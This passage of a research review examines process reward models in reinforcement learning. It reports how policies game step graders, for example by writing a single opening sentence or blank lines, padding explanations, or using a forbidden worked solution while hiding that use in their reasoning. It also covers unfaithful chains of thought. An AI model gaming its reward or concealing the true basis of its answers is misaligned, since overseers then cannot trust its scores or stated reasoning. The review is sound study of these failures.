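Ordinary mistakes are harder to detect than mismatched numbers. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) report in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM recognized 95% of the correct steps on PRMBench, another test of error detection, but only 31% of the incorrect ones. They attribute this leniency partly to the training data. In PRM800K, 73% of the step labels are positive though only 14% of the solutions are correct, because a failed solution usually contains many good steps before its first error. A PRM trained on such data can do well by accepting a step whenever it is unsure. Another PRM, GenPRM-7B, was less lenient, catching 74% of incorrect steps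 but accepting only 52% of correct ones.

Leniency matters more once a policy trains on the scores. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original policy π₀, and the best policy under that penalty is

π*(step) ∝ π₀(step) · exp(r / β)

where r is the PRM's score and β sets the strength of the penalty. The exponential magnifies errors in r. With β = 0.1, a wrong step that the PRM overrates by 0.3 becomes about 20 times as likely, relative to the other steps, as it would be with an accurate score.

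Wrongly accepted solutions also limit best-of-N selection. If a share p of the policy's solutions are correct, and a yes-or-no grader accepts every correct one along with a share α of the wrong ones, accuracy can't rise above

p / (p + (1 − p)α)

however many solutions the policy writes. With p and α both at one half, the ceiling is 67%. A grader that only makes the opposite mistake, rejecting good solutions, needs more attempts but has no such ceiling.

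### A small policy trained on scores alone

Tiwari and colleagues next trained a policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult American high-school math competition. They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the policy makes several attempts at each problem and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. The PRM's score was the only reward, and they tracked accuracy separately.

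With Skywork-1.5B as the grader, each solution's reward was the score of its last step. The reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 3–4%. The policy had learned to write elaborate but flawed mathematics.

With the Qwen PRM, the reward was the lowest score of any reasoning step. The reward reached 1.0 within the first 100 training steps, and accuracy dropped to zero. The policy had learned to write only one sentence for every problem: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

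The second result is weak evidence about whether the PRM can judge reasoning, because the sentence contains no error and even a perfect judge of correctness would accept it. When the lowest score sets the reward, adding another step can never raise it, so the safest solution is one harmless sentence. The main problem is that the reward doesn't require an answer.

For the Skywork run, the researchers tried to separate style from content. They took solutions by the trained policy to problems from the 2025 AIME, which it had not trained on, and reworded them without meaning to change the mathematics. The average score was 0.246 for the untrained policy's solutions, 0.641 for the trained policy's and 0.472 after rewording. The share of the gain that disappeared was

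(0.641 − 0.472) / (0.641 − 0.246) = 0.169 / 0.395 ≈ 43%

Tiwari and colleagues attribute this share to style. The drop is much larger than the 0.02 drop from rewording benchmark solutions under the larger Skywork PRM, so the policy probably found phrasing that its grader scores too highly. The exact percentage is less certain because it relies on the assumption that rewording the untrained policy's solutions would not have changed their scores. If rewording had also lowered those scores by 0.05, for example, the share due to style would be 30%. Rewording might also have changed the content, such as by dropping a step or hiding a gap in the reasoning, and only the last step's score was counted. The remaining 57% isn't evidence of better reasoning either, because accuracy hardly changed.

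The flat accuracy is weak evidence against PRMs. The 2024 AIME has 30 problems, so 3–4% is about one problem. A policy this small may be unable to learn to solve more problems under any reward, and Tiwari and colleagues did not train a comparison policy on final answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that even with larger starting models, of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, reinforcement learning consistently failed to bring meaningful improvement on AIME.

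### The same policy on easier problems

Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) provide the missing comparison in *VeriGate*. They trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter policy with the same Qwen PRM, but on problems from GSM8K and MATH, where the policy had room to improve. Their method, VeriGate, bases rewards on final answers whenever some attempts at a problem succeed and others fail. It uses the PRM only when every attempt fails, because final answers then give the policy nothing to learn from. The table shows accuracy (%) after training.

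| Policy and reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, final answers only | 71.1 | 39.8 |
| 1.5B, product of PRM step scores only | 31.2 | 14.2 |
| 1.5B, separate PRM step scores only | 67.7 | 34.0 |
| 1.5B, VeriGate | 72.1 | 41.6 |
| 7B, final answers only | 92.3 | 61.7 |
| 7B, product of PRM step scores only | 92.0 | 61.0 |
| 7B, VeriGate | 92.3 | 62.3 |

Multiplying the step scores into a single reward severely hurt the small policy. This is stronger evidence of harm than the AIME runs because the policy trained on final answers shows what the same model could have learned. On AIME, none of the 1.5B versions solved more than about one problem, whatever the reward. But much of the damage came from how training used the scores. The small policy reached 34.0% on MATH-500 with the PRM alone when each step kept its own credit and training compared that credit with the average for the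 same problem. The 7B policy lost almost nothing even when trained on the multiplied scores.

The choice of PRM also mattered. When the researchers trained the small policy on the product alone using the *Math-Shepherd* PRM, which they consider weaker, it scored 36.2% on MATH-500. A PRM that does worse on standard tests can evidently do less harm when used as a reward.

To check whether VeriGate improved the reasoning itself, Agrawal and colleagues scored the policies' solutions with both PRMs. The policy trained on the product of Qwen scores averaged 0.51 from the Qwen PRM but only 0.03 from the *Math-Shepherd* PRM. The VeriGate policy averaged 0.20 and 0.14. The first policy's gap is a clear sign of reward hacking, since it scored high only on the PRM it was trained on. The comparison is weaker evidence that VeriGate's reasoning was better. The *Math-Shepherd* PRM estimates the chance of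 a right answer, and fewer than 2% of either policy's answers in this test were right, so the first policy's 0.03 was more accurate than VeriGate's 0.14.

### Why DeepSeek's developers avoided PRMs

DeepSeek tried PRMs early in the development of R1 and gave them up. *DeepSeek-R1* lists three reasons. First, steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct, because automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Third, a learned grader "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes more computing power and complicates the process.

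The developers acknowledged that PRMs are good at ranking finished solutions and guiding a search, but found the benefit in large-scale reinforcement learning too small to justify the added computation. They also wrote that their failure doesn't rule out building strong reasoning models with such methods. They published no figures from the attempts, so it's unclear how the policies failed or which ways of combining step scores the developers tried.

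Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025) also consider it unstable to optimize PRM scores directly or simply mix them with outcome rewards. In *Beyond Correctness*, they instead use the scores to filter training solutions.

### Adding the scores up or taking the worst

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, argue that the main culprit is the usual way of giving credit. In standard reinforcement learning, a step gets credit for its own reward and all later ones. Their method, PURE, instead tries to maximize the score of the worst step:

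maximize E[min(r₁, …, rₙ)]

Every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst score as its credit, and later steps get zero.

Suppose a solution has four steps. The first two restate the problem and make a plan, the third contains a wrong calculation, and the fourth builds on it. (The scores are invented.)

| Step | PRM score | Credit when scores add up | Credit from the worst step |
|---|---|---|---|
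| 1. Restate the problem | 0.9 | 1.0 | −0.6 |
| 2. Make a plan | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.6 |
| 3. Calculate wrongly | −0.6 | −0.8 | −0.6 |
| 4. Build on the result | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |

When step scores are summed, training encourages the policy to restate the problem and plan, and discourages it from trying to calculate. The policy can then increase its reward by adding planning steps and never calculating. When the reward is the lowest step score instead, the policy gains nothing from a good opening if the calculation fails.

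Cheng and colleagues trained a PRM on PRM800K and used it to train three Qwen models. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training with summed credit collapsed at step 25. By step 80, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen from 39.5% before training to around 30%. The policy had learned to write thoughts about the problem without solving it. Setlur and colleagues saw similar behavior in policies that only rephrased the question.

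Worst-step credit gave much better results:

| Model | Before training | PRM only | Final answers only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

The combined runs used the process reward model (PRM) on all of the roughly 8,000 training problems and checked final answers on a random tenth of them. Runs that used the PRM needed about 30% as many training steps as the run that used only final answers to reach the same accuracy on MATH-500.

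These figures show that training on PRM scores alone can improve a policy substantially, but two details make them less impressive. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, nearly all of the combined run's lead comes from one small benchmark, AMC23, where it scored 82.5% and the other two runs scored 60.0%. On the remaining four benchmarks, all three training methods average between 45% and 46%. The reported scores also come from the best checkpoint saved during each run, so the PRM-only results are from before the policy began to exploit the PRM.

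That happened in every PRM-only run. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it began at step 270, when the PRM reward climbed and accuracy fell sharply. The policy's replies became empty or irrelevant, such as "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday." The PRM reads from left to right, so its score for such a line can't reflect the fact that no solution follows. Tiwari and colleagues' policy exploited the same kind of loophole with its single opening sentence, and taking the worst score doesn't close it.

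Checking a tenth of the final answers prevented this collapse in the main experiment. But when Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight on process rewards for Qwen2.5-7B, there was another collapse at step 365. Long, highly repetitive solutions had started to appear among those whose answers the checker marked correct, and the policy's accuracy dropped sharply within five updates. The checker could not penalize the repetition, and the PRM's training data had contained no such text.

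### The same data with different labels

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan et al., 2026) uses PURE to compare two PRMs trained on the same PRM800K solutions. The supervised PRM was trained on the dataset's step labels. The unsupervised PRM was trained without human labels or final answers, using the probability that a language model, given several solutions together, assigns to a plus or minus sign after each step.

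Both PRMs could fail as rewards, in different ways. On Qwen2.5-7B, the policy trained with the supervised PRM collapsed around iteration 30 and began to produce little more than blank lines, which the PRM still gave a reward of about 0.65. The policy trained with the unsupervised PRM collapsed around iteration 100 and began to stop after one sensible step. For example, when asked for the sum of the values of n for which |2n − 7| = 3, it wrote only that either 2n − 7 = 3 or 2n − 7 = −3, and the PRM gave this a reward of 0.99.

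Training the two Qwen math models with the unsupervised PRM finished without any sign of reward hacking, which counts against the view that such hacking is inevitable. With the supervised PRM, training collapsed on both models, in fewer than 50 iterations on the 7B model and after several hundred on the 1.5B model. The unsupervised PRM also improved accuracy more than rewarding final answers did. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 47.3% accuracy on three benchmarks when trained with this PRM alone and 43.2% when trained with final-answer rewards alone.

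Using the same code, the researchers also tried Cheng and colleagues' remedy of checking final answers on a tenth of the problems. It did not reliably delay the collapse, and in one run with the supervised PRM, the collapse came earlier. They suggest that checking more answers, or giving those checks more weight, might have helped.

Another experiment tested whether the difference came from the labels or from the method of training the PRM. Gadetsky and colleagues had the unsupervised PRM label the PRM800K solutions, then trained a new PRM on those labels with the ordinary supervised method. The policy trained with the new PRM stopped giving blank replies. It still exploited the PRM, but by writing an entire solution as one long step. In the printed example, the reasoning is sound and the answer is right. The kind of hacking therefore depended mainly on the labels. Writing a single long step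 was fairly harmless to the reasoning, although it defeats the purpose of scoring steps separately.

Better error detection doesn't seem to guarantee a better reward. The unsupervised PRM averaged about 48 on ProcessBench. Cheng and colleagues' PRM averaged 57.5, yet every policy trained on it alone eventually exploited it. The comparison is rough because the two PRMs were built on different models, but it agrees with the *Math-Shepherd* result above.

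Other training runs have also succeeded with step rewards alone. *rePIRL* (2026) inferred a PRM from expert solutions and trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on its scores without checking any final answers. Accuracy on MATH-500 improved by 13.6%. *Math-Shepherd* reported an earlier success. Taken together, the training runs don't support a general claim that policies learn only to raise their PRM scores. Some policies learned to solve more problems, some stopped solving them, and several improved at first and then stopped solving them.

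### When the grader makes no mistakes

In mathematics, it's hard to know how much of a failure to blame on the grader's mistakes. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built a setting where a program can grade reasons exactly. The model has to explain why a set of rules would allow or block an action by a software agent. Ten features describe each case, such as the tool, the user's role and the target domain. There are only 124,416 possible cases, so the program can find every smallest set of features that settles a decision regardless of the rest. It rewards an explanation for citing those features and no others:

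reward = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of cited features that matter, and R is the share of a sufficient set that the explanation cites. Long explanations and wrong decisions lose points.

Training a 4-billion-parameter model on the exact reward raised its average score from 0.731 to 0.871 on sets of rules it had not seen. So the process reward improved the model's stated reasons when the grader was accurate, as supporters of step rewards expect.

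The researchers then replaced the exact grader with flawed ones but kept recording the true score. One flawed grader checked only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision, and the model learned to cite nearly every feature. In one late example, it listed eight features when three were enough. Its reward reached 0.940 while its true score fell to 0.667. Another flawed grader, which also ignored irrelevant features, led to the same padding. Using a language model as the judge did no harm, because its mistakes rarely changed which of two explanations ranked higher.

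Rewarding only the correct decision was not much better for the explanations. The model already made the correct decision in nearly every attempt, so 137 of the 150 training steps gave it nothing to learn from, and the true score drifted down to 0.714.

Relative to how often they misranked explanations, graders that were too generous did more damage than graders that were too strict, which fits Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues' warning about leniency. The size of the difference is uncertain, though, and Arunkumar and colleagues cite a GSM8K experiment in which randomly rejecting correct answers was worse than randomly accepting wrong ones.

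### Invalid steps and idle steps

Most of the failures in these training runs don't fit the critics' strong claim that plausible steps with no effect on the answer will crowd out the steps that drive it. In Tiwari and colleagues' Skywork run, the policy produced high-scoring solutions with wrong answers. The grader was therefore rewarding invalid reasoning, but the policy may still have used that reasoning to reach its answers.

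The policies that collapsed to writing only an opening sentence or a blank line gave no answer, so no step could have driven one. The policy that put its whole solution into one step may have reached an answer that depended on every line of that step.

Some of the experiments resemble tests of whether steps drive the answer, but they changed the PRM's input, not the policy's. Xu and colleagues removed steps from solutions, as in Lanham and colleagues' truncation test, but measured the change in a PRM's score rather than in the policy's answer. Tiwari and colleagues gave the reworded solutions to the PRM and did not have the policy continue from them.

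Better accuracy under PURE doesn't show that the policy relies on its written steps either, because the policy might be getting better at finding answers before it writes any. None of these studies compared policies trained on step scores with policies trained on final answers by cutting or corrupting their reasoning to see how much each relied on it.

Arunkumar and colleagues' exact grader measures what they call "causal fidelity", meaning that the cited features determine the decision under the rules. Even this grader doesn't show whether the model used those features to reach its verdict. The model could cite the right three features but have relied on a fourth, such as a user role that usually went with blocked requests in training.

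## Correct answers reached through flawed steps

A *flawed-step success* is a solution that contains at least one invalid step but still ends in the right answer. Outcome rewards give such solutions full credit, which is one of the main arguments for step rewards. But these solutions also lend some support to critics of step rewards, because a right answer after a wrong step suggests that the policy may have found the answer some other way. How strongly it suggests this depends on what happened to the error.

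### What happens to the error

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) collected examples of correct answers reached through flawed steps in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, using ordinary questions without planted hints or edited reasoning. Sometimes the model never uses the flawed step. In one problem, a dragon's flames reach 1,000 feet, Polly can throw a javelin 1,200 feet, and the model must work out how far beyond the flames she can stand and still hit the dragon. Llama 3.3 70B wrote that she must stay at least one foot outside the flames' range to be safe, which is slightly wrong, since any distance over 1,000 feet would do. It then subtracted 1,000 from 1,200 and answered 200, without using the extra foot.

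Errors can also cancel each other out. DeepSeek V3 was given a problem in which a banana costs the difference between the prices of an orange and a pear. It calculated that an orange costs $30 and a pear $90, but subtracted the larger price from the smaller and got −$60. It then assumed that the problem contained a mistake, dropped the minus sign, and reached the right total. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) give a clearer example in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*. A solution gets a probability of 9/20 instead of 7/22, but the question asks for the sum of the numerator and denominator, which is 29 for both fractions.

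In other cases the model silently corrects itself. In one problem, Bernadette has a 16-minute drive and wants to arrive five minutes before Wayne. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that she must leave 9 minutes before he arrives, which would make her late. In the next step it got 9 minutes again, but then gave the right figure, 21 minutes, without acknowledging the earlier mistake. The text doesn't show whether the model noticed the error or just never used the number. Arcuschin and colleagues face the same difficulty with the dragon solution, which they list as a silent correction even though, according to the accompanying note, nothing later refers to the faulty step.

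An invalid step can also reach a true conclusion, so later steps have no false result to cancel or correct. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to find every n for which 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive integers. For n = 2, it tried one set of values, which failed. It then wrote that a careful examination had ruled out every n from 2 upwards. The conclusion is true, but one failed attempt doesn't prove it. The model may have guessed, remembered the answer, or worked out more than it wrote.

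### How common flawed-step successes are

Silent corrections seem to be rare. Arcuschin and colleagues found them in at most 0.12% of five models' correct answers on GSM8K and about 2% on MATH. They suspected that even these came from models that had seen the answers in training.

Unproved leaps are more common on problems from the Putnam, a very hard university competition. Manual review confirmed them in 13 of 69 correct answers from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 5 of 114 when the same model could reason at length first, and 2 of 172 from DeepSeek-R1. The counts depend heavily on the judge, since a newer model flagged 24, 26 and 17 of the same answers, respectively. Memorization can't easily explain all the leaps, because they also appeared on an exam released after the models' training data ended.

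The researchers then had Claude 3.7 Sonnet try its 13 problems again, twice each. Of the 26 attempts, 17 contained a leap, and only 5 of those reached the right answer. Of the 9 attempts without a leap, 8 reached it. Attempts with a leap therefore usually failed on these problems, and a study limited to correct answers includes only the ones that happened to succeed.

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, December 2024) is the best-known measurement of how the share of correct answers with at least one flawed step changes with problem difficulty. Mathematicians looked for the first error in solutions by twelve open models. The table shows this share.

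| Problems | Flawed-step successes among correct answers |
|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 3.5% |
| MATH (competition) | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad) | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad) | 51.8% |

Annotators counted a missing justification as an error, and the researchers discarded about 30% of solutions because too few annotators agreed, so the exact figures are uncertain. But for every model, the share of correct answers reached through flawed steps rose with problem difficulty. Longer solutions explain little of this increase. Solutions had about five steps on GSM8K and eight on Omni-MATH, so if every step had the same chance of error, the rate would have risen only from 3.5% on GSM8K to between 5% and 6% on Omni-MATH.

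A formula from Ye and colleagues suggests a simpler explanation. Let α be the chance that a policy reasons validly and ε the chance that invalid reasoning happens to end in the right answer. If valid reasoning always succeeds, the share of correct answers with flawed reasoning is

ε(1 − α) / (α + ε(1 − α))

With ε fixed at 0.1, the share of correct answers reached through flawed steps is about 1% when the policy reasons validly nine times in ten, 9% when it does so half the time, and 47% when it does so one time in ten. This share can grow just because valid solutions become scarce. It should therefore fall on a given test as models improve, which may be why Wang and colleagues found so few flawed-step successes on MATH-500.

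Newer models still show the pattern on harder problems. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) measured "solution hacking", where a model gets the right answer by a shortcut such as guessing or numerical search instead of the derivation the problem was meant to test. The rate was 2.2% on common mathematics problems, 28.3% on olympiad problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Shortcuts accounted for 8.2% to 44.1% of correct answers, depending on the model.

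A hack in this sense can consist entirely of valid steps. In the paper's main example, a model had to find six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product. It took the sixth root, tested the odd numbers nearby, and multiplied candidates until their product matched. Because a number has only one prime factorization, the match proves that the answer is correct, and a step grader would be right to accept the solution.

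Ren and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because their automatic detector caught only 61% of the hacks that experts identified. But their agreement figures imply that the detector also flagged about 17% of the solutions experts considered clean, so it could overstate the rate where hacks are uncommon.

### Miracle steps

Mang and colleagues sorted into types the cases where a 4-billion-parameter model trained on final answers reached a correct answer through flawed steps. In the most striking type, the *miracle step*, the model suddenly writes the right result after confused or wrong work. In one solution, it obtained x = −827 from a wrong equation, then wrote the correct value, x = 73, on the next line.

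To find the source of these answers, the researchers had the model answer without any reasoning and collected its 64 likeliest answers. These included the right one for 83% of the problems whose solutions had miracle steps and 63% of those whose solutions had other flaws. The researchers think this suggests that the model partly remembers the answers, but acknowledge that the link is only a correlation. Having the right answer among 64 candidates is also much weaker than knowing it. For one competition problem, the list included 312, 208, 325 and 1,040 as well as the correct 468.

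Larger models also reach correct answers through flawed reasoning. On 32 problems where all of the small model's correct answers had flawed reasoning, so did 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers and 12 of o4-mini's 25. These rates are a poor guide to other problems because the researchers chose this set for being hard to solve with sound reasoning.

### Training against flawed steps

Ye and colleagues designed a filter, PROF, to remove flawed-step successes from the solutions a policy learns from. It scores each solution by

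c = (average PRM step score − penalty) × r

where r is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and the penalty applies to solutions with only one step or too many. Training keeps the correct solutions with the highest scores. The wrong solutions are either a random selection or a selection that also uses the step scores. The reward itself still depends only on the answer, so the policy can't earn more by pleasing the PRM. But solutions that please it are more likely to stay in the training data, which leaves a weaker pressure in the same direction.

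According to another model's audit, 26% of the starting policy's correct answers had flawed reasoning. Dropping the half of these correct answers with the lowest PRM scores removed 66% of the flawed ones, which reduced the flawed share from 26% to about 18%. Dropping a random half would have removed 50% of the flawed ones.

After training, the share on test problems was 8% with outcome rewards alone and 6% with the filter. If the audits before and after training are comparable, outcome rewards produced most of the drop, as the formula with α predicts for a policy that has improved at mathematics. Adding the PRM's scores directly to the reward worked worse than either method. The policy learned to write long, repetitive steps, and its average accuracy fell below that of the policy trained with outcome rewards alone.

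Mang and colleagues replaced the outcome reward with a score for the whole solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a marking scheme for each problem, and a smaller model learned to use it to score solutions from 0 to 10. Training on these scores cut the number of miracle steps from 175 to 50, but errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118. The researchers attribute this rise to longer derivations, which leave more room for small mistakes. Idle text would also produce such errors, since a mistake in a step the policy doesn't use can't affect the answer.

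### Two methods called FaithRL

Two teams independently named their training methods FaithRL. Both methods reward "faithful" steps, but neither team uses "faithful" to mean that a step drives the answer.

*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (Nie, Deng and colleagues, 2026) counts a reasoning step as faithful if the supplied documents support it. A small checking model scores each sentence of the reasoning +1 or −1, and these scores count only when the final answer is right. When the checker finds an unsupported sentence, the model being trained also writes a new continuation from just before that sentence, so that training can compare the two versions.

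When the researchers tested one small model on questions about news articles, the articles supported 67% of its answers, but only 6% of its chains of thought were free of unsupported sentences. Some of those sentences had little to do with the answer, so the researchers removed steps in turn to find the ones that mattered most. Even when they counted only these key steps, just 39% of chains were fully supported.

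The unsupported sentences were not always harmless. When the researchers turned them into new questions, two small models answered wrongly 59% and 49% of the time. Those figures are high partly because the researchers selected, from each set of five candidate questions, the one that caused the most errors.

Gui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FaithRL*, require more than support. A step is faithful if it uses only the evidence needed to answer the question, so a true but irrelevant statement fails. The method multiplies the credit for each step by

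M = V + m(1 − V) if the solution scored above average

M = (1 − V) + mV otherwise

where V is 1 for a faithful step and 0 for any other, and m is a discount below 1. Faithful steps get full credit in good solutions and a reduced penalty in bad ones.

The method's reward for the final answer also discourages guessing. If a policy initially answers 60% of questions correctly and 30% incorrectly, it gets 0.3 for a right answer, −0.6 for a wrong one, and 0 for saying "I don't know" to a question it could have answered. Answering then has a positive expected reward only if the policy has more than a two-thirds chance of being right. On questions that require combining several documents, the method reduced wrong answers by 4.7 points and raised correct ones by 1.6 points compared with earlier reinforcement learning methods.

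Gui and colleagues say their objective ensures that every step makes a necessary contribution to the deduction, but this claim is about the written argument. Suppose a question asks where a film's director was born, one document names the director, and another gives the birthplace. A policy that learned the birthplace in training can still cite both documents. Its steps would be faithful under both definitions, even if it would have given the same answer without them.

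### A comparison with and without step rewards

*GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026), a test of reasoning about supplied documents, makes this distinction explicit. It separates *context faithfulness*, whether the documents support a step, from *process faithfulness*, whether the step reflects how the model reached its answer, and measures only context faithfulness. Of the chains in the test with at least one unsupported step, 49.5% still reached the right answer. This figure isn't comparable with the ProcessBench rates, which give the share of correct answers that contain a flaw. The researchers also deliberately chose chains on which automatic judges disagreed.

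They also trained three sizes of Qwen3 with either a reward for the answer alone or an added reward from a PRM that checks each step against the documents. The table shows how well the documents supported the steps, as scored by a Qwen judge and a Gemma judge.

| Policy | Before training | Answer reward | Answer and step rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 67.7 / 68.2 | 63.6 / 64.8 | 74.6 / 74.1 |
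| 4B | 77.3 / 74.3 | 77.7 / 75.6 | 78.7 / 76.2 |
| 8B | 78.3 / 78.4 | 76.1 / 77.5 | 79.1 / 79.8 |

Rewarding only answers made the steps less well supported in the smallest and largest policies. Adding step rewards more than reversed the decline and improved the answers at every size. This is good evidence that step rewards can change what a policy writes without reducing accuracy. The size of the improvement is less certain because the Qwen judge had also helped label the PRM's training data, so the policies were partly trained to write steps that this judge would rate highly.

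### Two repairs with the same error rate

A policy can get rid of a flawed step in two ways. It can learn to reason better, so that valid steps lead it to the answer, or it can keep reaching the answer as before and write a cleaner derivation. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) defines *post-hoc reasoning* as steps built to justify an answer that the model has already settled on. Removing the mistakes from such a derivation doesn't change how the model reached the answer.

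Suppose a policy gives 100 correct answers, 40 of which it would have given whatever steps it wrote. Half of those 40 come with flawed derivations, and the other 60 answers have none. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Answers that depend on the steps | Answers reached otherwise | Flawed derivations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| After better reasoning | 90 | 10 | 5 |
| After cleaner writing | 60 | 40 | 5 |

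Both repairs reduce the measured error rate from 20% to 5%. Neither a grader nor an auditor who reads only the solutions could tell the repairs apart.

Other common measures don't show whether the steps drive the answer either. Ye and colleagues restarted solutions from intermediate steps and found that the PROF policy reached the right answer more often than the policy trained on outcomes alone. They count this as better reasoning, but a policy that had the answer before writing any steps would score highest on this measure.

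Accuracy is somewhat more informative, because a policy can't solve new problems just by writing more tidily. In Mang and colleagues' experiment, the share of competition exam problems that the policy answered correctly at least once in 1,024 attempts rose from about 58% to 84%. The policy must have become better at finding answers, though perhaps partly through calculations it didn't write down.

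A model can also lower its error rate by declining to answer. When Ren and colleagues told a model not to use shortcuts and let it abstain, the hacked share of its correct answers on a set of hard mathematics problems fell from about 19% to 6%. The model received no extra training, and it abstained on 27% of the problems.

### An experiment that could tell them apart

Separating the two repairs requires a causal test on the same problems before and after training. One design would be:

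1. Train two copies of a policy on the same problems, one with outcome rewards and one with added step rewards. Train a third copy with step rewards and the right answer in its prompt, and leave the answer there during testing. This copy shows what a derivation of a known answer looks like under the test.
2. Choose unseen problems on which the original policy often produces flawed-step successes. Sample new solutions for the measurements, because the ones used to choose the problems would exaggerate the initial error rate.
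3. Have graders who don't know which policy wrote a solution look for invalid steps in the correct solutions.
4. Run the mistake-insertion test on each correct solution, changing an intermediate result that the answer seems to rest on and letting the policy finish many times. Record D, the share of continuations that end in the answer the altered result implies, minus the share that end there when the result is left alone.
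5. Measure how often each policy gives the right answer without writing any reasoning.

The effect of the step rewards on the policy's use of its steps is then

(D_after − D_before) with step rewards − (D_after − D_before) with outcome rewards

The policy's error rate should fall whether it learned to reason better through its text or only to write more cleanly. In the first case, D should also rise on the problems where its derivations used to be flawed, while in the second it should stay low, as in the copy that has the answer in its prompt.

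A low D has other possible causes. The policy may repair the altered number, so the researchers should also make it answer immediately after the change. Training may also have improved the policy's unwritten calculation. If so, it should solve more problems than before when it answers without writing out any reasoning. The researchers can also change the numbers in the problem. A policy that learned the method should still succeed, while one that only memorized the answer should fail or repeat the old answer.

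The experiment would need graders to check roughly 2,500 correct solutions from each policy to distinguish error rates as close as the 8% and 6% that Ye and colleagues reported. This assumes the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

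## What happens when the real basis of an answer would be marked down

The conflict framework predicts that a policy will learn to leave its real method out of its reasoning when an honest account would lose reward. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) set up this situation in *Truthful or Fabricated?* by giving a model useful information, telling it not to use that information, and scoring its responses with a text-only reward model.

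### A forbidden solution and a forbidden stereotype

In the maths setting, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, answered multiple-choice algebra problems. Its prompt contained a "math book" that included the worked solution to the problem, and an instruction not to use the book's solutions. In the pronoun setting, the model chose "he" or "she" (or a similar pair) to complete a sentence about someone with a named profession. Its prompt included an instruction not to rely on stereotypes about which gender does which job.

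To check whether the model used the forbidden cue anyway, the researchers also gave it each question without the cue. They replaced the worked solution with one to an unrelated problem, or the profession with a neutral word such as "person". A larger model judged whether each response acknowledged relying on the cue, which, like the hint tests, measures only disclosure.

The model broke the rule even before any reward was involved. When the prompt included the solution, its most likely response was correct for 74.8% of the maths problems, compared with 56.7% without it, but the model admitted using the solution in only 1.6% of responses. In one pronoun question, a dental assistant tells a patient that "she" or "he" will be starting the procedure soon. The model wrote that it would make no assumptions about the assistant's gender, then chose "she", saying that explaining is typically associated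 with female speakers. When "person" replaced "dental assistant", the same reason still applied, but the model chose "he".

To check what the reward would encourage, the researchers also had a larger model write three answers to each of 200 maths problems. One was wrong, one was right and mentioned using the solutions, and one was right but didn't mention them. Without the instruction, the reward model gave both right answers high scores. With the instruction, the score fell for the right answer that mentioned using the solutions and stayed high for the other. A policy could therefore get the best score by using the solution and leaving it out of the explanation.

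### Selecting the best of sixteen responses

The policy then wrote 16 responses to each question, and a reward model with 27 billion parameters picked one. The table gives percentages of responses.

| Measure | One response | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Maths: correct, solution in the prompt | 74.7 | 93.3 |
| Maths: correct, solution removed | 57.7 | 78.2 |
| Maths: admits using the solution | 2.2 | 1.2 |
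| Pronouns: stereotyped, profession in the prompt | 56.9 | 73.1 |
| Pronouns: stereotyped, profession removed | 49.0 | 50.0 |
| Pronouns: admits using a stereotype | 22.9 | 32.6 |

In maths, accuracy rose by 18.6 points while admissions became even rarer. Most of the rise may have nothing to do with selection for concealed cheating, because a good reward model picks out correct answers wherever they come from, and accuracy rose by 20.5 points when there was no solution to copy. The advantage of having the forbidden solution shrank slightly, from 17.0 points to 15.1, though it had little room to grow with accuracy so close to 100%. The fall in admissions is also tiny, since 1.2% of 254 test problems is three responses.

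The pronoun results are almost the reverse. Selection hardly changed the answers when the profession was missing, but made them much more stereotyped when it was there. The profession's effect on the answers grew from 7.9 points to 23.1, so the reward model clearly favoured responses that relied on the cue, although admissions of relying on it also rose.

It is hard to say whether they rose enough, because the judge was unreliable in this setting. On a hand-checked sample, its F1 score for spotting admissions (which combines the share of admissions it found with the share of its finds that were right) was 0.90 in maths but only 0.65 for pronouns, mainly because it flagged admissions that weren't there. When the sentence named no profession, it still flagged them in 10.3% of single responses and 8.1% of selected ones. If those are false alarms that occur equally often when a profession is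 named, genuine admissions rose from about 12.6% to 24.5%, nearly as much as the profession's effect on the answers did. With a smaller, 8-billion-parameter reward model, the profession's effect grew only to 11.7 points and admissions barely changed.

### Training on the reward model's preferences

Ferreira and colleagues also trained the policy itself, using *direct preference optimization* (DPO). The policy wrote ten responses to each training question, and a reward model ranked them. Training then made the top response more likely relative to the bottom one. The table gives results (%) based on the policy's majority answer from 16 attempts at each test question.

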